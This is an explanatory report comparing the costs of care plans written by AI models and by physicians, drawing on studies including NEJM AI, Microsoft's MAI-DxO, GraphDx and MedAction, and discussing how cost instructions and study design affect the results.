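*AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (Yeşil, 2026) puts the gap between AI and human doctors at $105 for tests and $111 for referrals. The referral figures here are each total minus the cost of tests. The two amounts make up the whole difference, so the totals evidently exclude the extra medicines.

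The physician ordered no tests in about 133 of the 200 visits. Depending on the model, the AI added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits (roughly 60 to 105). Goldhaber-Fiebert gives this as the main reason for the higher cost. The most common additions were routine blood tests: a complete blood count, a metabolic panel, cholesterol, thyroid function and haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

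Much of the physicians' cost advantage came from recognising when a patient needed no tests. Their $71 average comes entirely from the 67 visits in which they ordered tests, at about $212 per visit. That is more than the models' average of $176 across all visits.

Every system ordered more expensive care than the physicians did. The cheapest general-purpose model averaged $209 a visit, more than twice the physicians' figure, and the most expensive averaged $599. The medical systems averaged 2.7 to 3.5 times the physicians' cost.

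The models spent much less when told to save money, though still more than the physicians. Yeşil reports that an instruction to consider cost brought the average down to 2.5 times the physicians', or about $240, and that a stricter one, to be parsimonious but safe, brought it down to 1.4 times, or about $136. The stricter instruction cut the models' original spending by more than half.

Aran and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The comparison describes the pattern but doesn't explain it well, because a model isn't at risk of being sued. A simpler explanation is that a model asked for a plan tends to write a thorough one, and adding a blood test to the list takes no extra effort.

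Some of the extra care was worthwhile. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had omitted. The study didn't track patient outcomes, so it can't show how much of the $216 gap was waste.

The physicians' figure may also be too low, because a note doesn't always record everything a doctor orders. And the pricing step could count a thyroid test as ordered when a model only wrote that it was worth considering if the symptoms persist. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the result. If the physicians had ordered as much as the models, their notes would have left out more than two thirds of their spending.

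### How the design differs from Microsoft's

The *NEJM AI* study and Microsoft's both compare the cost of care chosen by AI and by doctors, but they have little else in common.

| | *NEJM AI* study | Microsoft's study in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 outpatient and emergency visits | 304 hard teaching cases and 325 emergency admissions |
| Task | Write one plan | Ask, test, see the results and diagnose |
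| AI tested | Plain models, with and without instructions to save money | Plain models and MAI-DxO |
| Physicians | The doctors who treated the patients | Generalists working in a simulation |
| Prices | Medicare rates | Hospital list prices |
| Referrals | Allowed and priced | Not allowed |
| Physicians' average cost | $97 | $4,725 on the teaching cases |

The physicians' bill was almost 50 times higher in Microsoft's study. List prices account for some of the difference, but most of it must come from differences between the patients, since every case in SDBench had a disease to find.

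The choice of physicians matters almost as much. The *NEJM AI* baseline comes from doctors whose patients would have had to undergo and pay for the tests, so these doctors are probably harder for an AI system to undercut than the ones in SDBench.

Stepwise testing can also save money, because a model that writes a single plan has to list every test it might want before seeing any results. In Microsoft's preprint, making MAI-DxO wait for each result before its next request cut spending by about a fifth. A similar cut would reduce the $314 to about $250, still about 2.6 times the cost of the tests the treating physicians ordered. The one-off format could therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

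### Plain models in both studies

One possible explanation for the differing results is that plain models overspend, and MAI-DxO saves money because Microsoft designed it to. The preprint supports this, since off-the-shelf o3 cost about 2.6 times as much as the physicians, and so does the *Science* study, where GPT-5 on its own cost about 1.8 times as much. Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) also reports that ChatGPT was more likely than emergency physicians to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics.

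The instructions also fit this explanation, since only MAI-DxO has a role that can veto expensive tests. In the *NEJM AI* study, a sentence or two about cost reduced spending substantially without a panel. A better prompt might therefore achieve some of MAI-DxO's savings. Testing this would require running GPT-5 in SDBench with a cost-conscious instruction and no panel.

But this reading doesn't explain why GPT-4o spent 7% less than the physicians in the preprint, when every model in the *NEJM AI* study spent at least twice as much as the doctors. Case difficulty may be the reason. A weak model can spend less than doctors on a hard case by stopping too early, but on an ordinary visit where the doctor orders nothing, even one blood test makes the model spend more.

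It also does not explain why instructions to limit costs brought MAI-DxO's spending well below that of physicians but left the models in the *NEJM AI* study spending more than physicians. MAI-DxO's $2,241 setting cost 73% less than GPT-5 on its own. The same cut would reduce the cost of the $314 plans to about $84, slightly less than the physicians spent.

There is little reason to expect a cut of that size, though. A spending limit suited to a $2,241 work-up would never affect a $314 plan. Any saving would have to come from the panel deciding that the patient needs no tests, and Microsoft's teaching cases never called for that decision. Even on the emergency cases, the panel barely changed GPT-5's costs.

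Both studies found that today's plain models tend to order more than doctors do. The *NEJM AI* study did not test MAI-DxO, so its results don't conflict with the other study's results for that system.

### A study in which models held back

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health provider Clalit published a more favourable result in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to Hayadan's *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (2026), they built 225 clinical scenarios from 15 recommendations by Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. Some scenarios described patients who needed no test or treatment. The researchers added details to matching versions that justified the test or treatment, so a model could not score well by always refusing.

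In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, Swan (2026) reports that six commercial models advised against the unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against a necessary one in only 0.6%. They did much worse where doctors disagree. They recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and unnecessary ultrasound scans for small, incidentally found thyroid nodules in 42.8%. On identical cases, the models' rates of unnecessary recommendations ranged from under 10% to 80%.

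This seems to conflict with the finding that models add tests to half or more of the visits where a doctor ordered none. One difference is that each scenario in the Israeli study was built around a well-known example of waste, which was probably in the models' training data. For example, advising against an MRI for simple back pain is a familiar exam answer. The blood tests in the *NEJM AI* study are cheap and individually easy to justify, so there is less reason to leave them out.

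Small error rates also add up over a whole plan. Suppose a model considers ten unnecessary tests for each patient and wrongly recommends each one 5.4% of the time, independently of the others. It will recommend at least one for about 43% of patients, which is close to the lower end of the 45% to 79% range. A model could therefore do well in the Israeli study and still overspend when writing complete plans.

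The Israeli researchers counted recommendations, and Swan reports no prices. Their result shows that models can reproduce many of the rules about avoiding waste, but not that following a model's advice would cost less than following a doctor's.

### An outside test of MAI-DxO

*GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent check on MAI-DxO, though it comes from the developers of a rival system. They ran both systems in their own simulator, where an AI agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. They used 200 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. They tested each system with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3 as the language model.

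A language model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 10, and the success rates below count scores of at least 8.

| Cases | Model | Cost alone | Cost with MAI-DxO | Success alone | Success with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V3 | $1,063 | $2,460 | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| MedQA | Kimi-k2 | $1,457 | $2,221 | 66.8% | 64.0% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.3 | $1,857 | $3,029 | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | DeepSeek-V3 | $737 | $1,497 | 56.8% | 45.0% |
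| MIMIC-IV | Kimi-k2 | $1,041 | $957 | 54.2% | 45.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | Llama-3.3 | $1,164 | $1,820 | 50.3% | 30.8% |

MAI-DxO raised costs by between 52% and 132% in five of the six pairings. The exception was Kimi-k2 on the hospital records, where costs fell by 8%. The success rate improved only for DeepSeek-V3 on the exam cases. In Microsoft's results, by contrast, MAI-DxO both lowered GPT-5's costs and made it more accurate.

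Tan and colleagues blame the panel's complexity. They argue that a model must follow instructions well to play all the roles, and that messy hospital notes confuse the debate. Consistent with this, Llama-3.3 took about four turns on its own but 17 inside MAI-DxO, so the panel apparently kept investigating without reaching a conclusion.

But weaker models can't be the whole explanation, because in Microsoft's preprint they gained the most accuracy from the panel. Differences between the cases may explain some of the disagreement. On its own, o3 spent an average of $7,850 on Microsoft's teaching cases, so the panel had a lot of spending to cut. The models here spent $737 to $1,857, and a panel that has to challenge the leading diagnosis can easily add more tests than it removes.

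Tan and colleagues may also have tested a different version of MAI-DxO from Microsoft's, since outsiders without the panel's prompts probably have to rebuild it from the preprint's description. They also had an interest in their own system doing better, and their main results give one MAI-DxO figure per model and don't separate versions with and without a spending limit. Their test is evidence that the savings don't automatically carry over to other models and cases, but it doesn't show Microsoft's figures are wrong. A proper reproduction would run Microsoft's own panel with GPT-5 on the same NEJM cases.

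### Systems that calculate the trade-off

GraphDx, the rival system, calculates some of what MAI-DxO decides through discussion. A language model first maps which findings are typical of which diseases and which tests reveal those findings. A separate program scores the diseases as evidence comes in. It then ranks tests by how much they would help distinguish between the leading diseases, divided by a figure that rises with the test's price and invasiveness.

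Tan and colleagues write that GraphDx uses a shortcut because a full value-of-information calculation would take too much computing for a live conversation. The shortcut can miss the test with the largest net benefit, but GraphDx still cost 21% to 54% less than the plain models and succeeded in 79% to 93% of cases.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using Llama-3.3 on the exam cases. The model alone cost $1,857 a case. Adding the map reduced this to $1,286, and then adding the program that scores diseases and ranks tests reduced it to $1,066. Most of the saving therefore came from the map's organised medical knowledge, and the rest from calculating which test to order.

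The dollar figures are rough. Medical experts reviewed 143 of the simulator's cost estimates and found an average error of $226, about two thirds of GraphDx's lowest average bill of $341. Averaging over 200 cases would mostly cancel out random errors, but not a consistent mistake about one kind of test.

*MedAction* (2026) instead trains a model to diagnose step by step. On 100 hard cases, the trained model ordered $1,011 of tests per case, priced with US government fee schedules, and was right 70% of the time. Before training, the model ordered $841 of tests per case and was right 46% of the time. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore cost about $700, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for each of the last few in Microsoft's study. The difference is understandable, since a system that is wrong half the time is easier to improve than one that is already right 80% of the time.

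OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, cost $1,162 on the same cases and was right 62% of the time. The trained model was cheaper and more accurate than o3-mini, but more expensive than its base model because it investigated for longer. Like Microsoft's results, these show that how much a model spends on tests depends heavily on how its developers set it up. The published cost comparisons for GraphDx and MedAction are only between AI systems, so they can't show whether either would spend less than a doctor.

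*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that letting a model request tests in free text, as SDBench does, makes its choices harder for clinicians to audit, and proposes a fixed set of evidence types for the model to choose from. A fixed set would also make pricing easier, because nobody would have to guess which billing code matches an order, but a rare disease may need a test that isn't in the set.

### Evidence from real care

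In a hospital or clinic, an AI system's advice affects spending only if somebody follows it, as Aran and colleagues stress. They argue that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order, and that using the models without a clinician could add the full excess cost. If doctors followed the models' advice often enough to add a tenth of the $216 gap, the average cost of a visit would rise by about $22, or 22%.

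Clinicians change their decisions in response to AI advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* evaluated a language model at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after the model's feedback. The workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. On-site physicians saw the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which plans had AI help, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

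A similar design would work well for measuring spending, because it produces two plans for the same patient, one before the AI's advice and one after. Researchers could price both plans and see how much the advice raised or lowered the cost. The Nigerian health workers may have relied on the model more than experienced American physicians would, so the share of changed plans could be much lower elsewhere.

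Better test choices don't necessarily lower bills, either. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that Google's medical system AMIE produced more accurate testing and treatment plans than physicians in simulated cases. A more accurate plan might lower the bill by dropping a needless scan or raise it by adding a necessary one.

David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT, said in 2025 that the savings in Microsoft's preprint needed testing in practice. Microsoft's clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center is the most direct chance to test them. The hospital's past records, which supplied the emergency cases in *Science*, could also show what doctors there order without the system.

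To measure savings, the study would have to record every test, include a comparison group whose doctors work without MAI-DxO, and keep counting tests after the first diagnosis, so that a biopsy moved from the emergency department to a clinic two weeks later doesn't look like a saving. If individual bills vary as much as they did in the rough calculation for SDBench, with a standard deviation equal to the average, the study would need about 60 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 50% saving. To detect a 10% saving, which would still be valuable to a hospital, it would need nearly 1,600 in each group.
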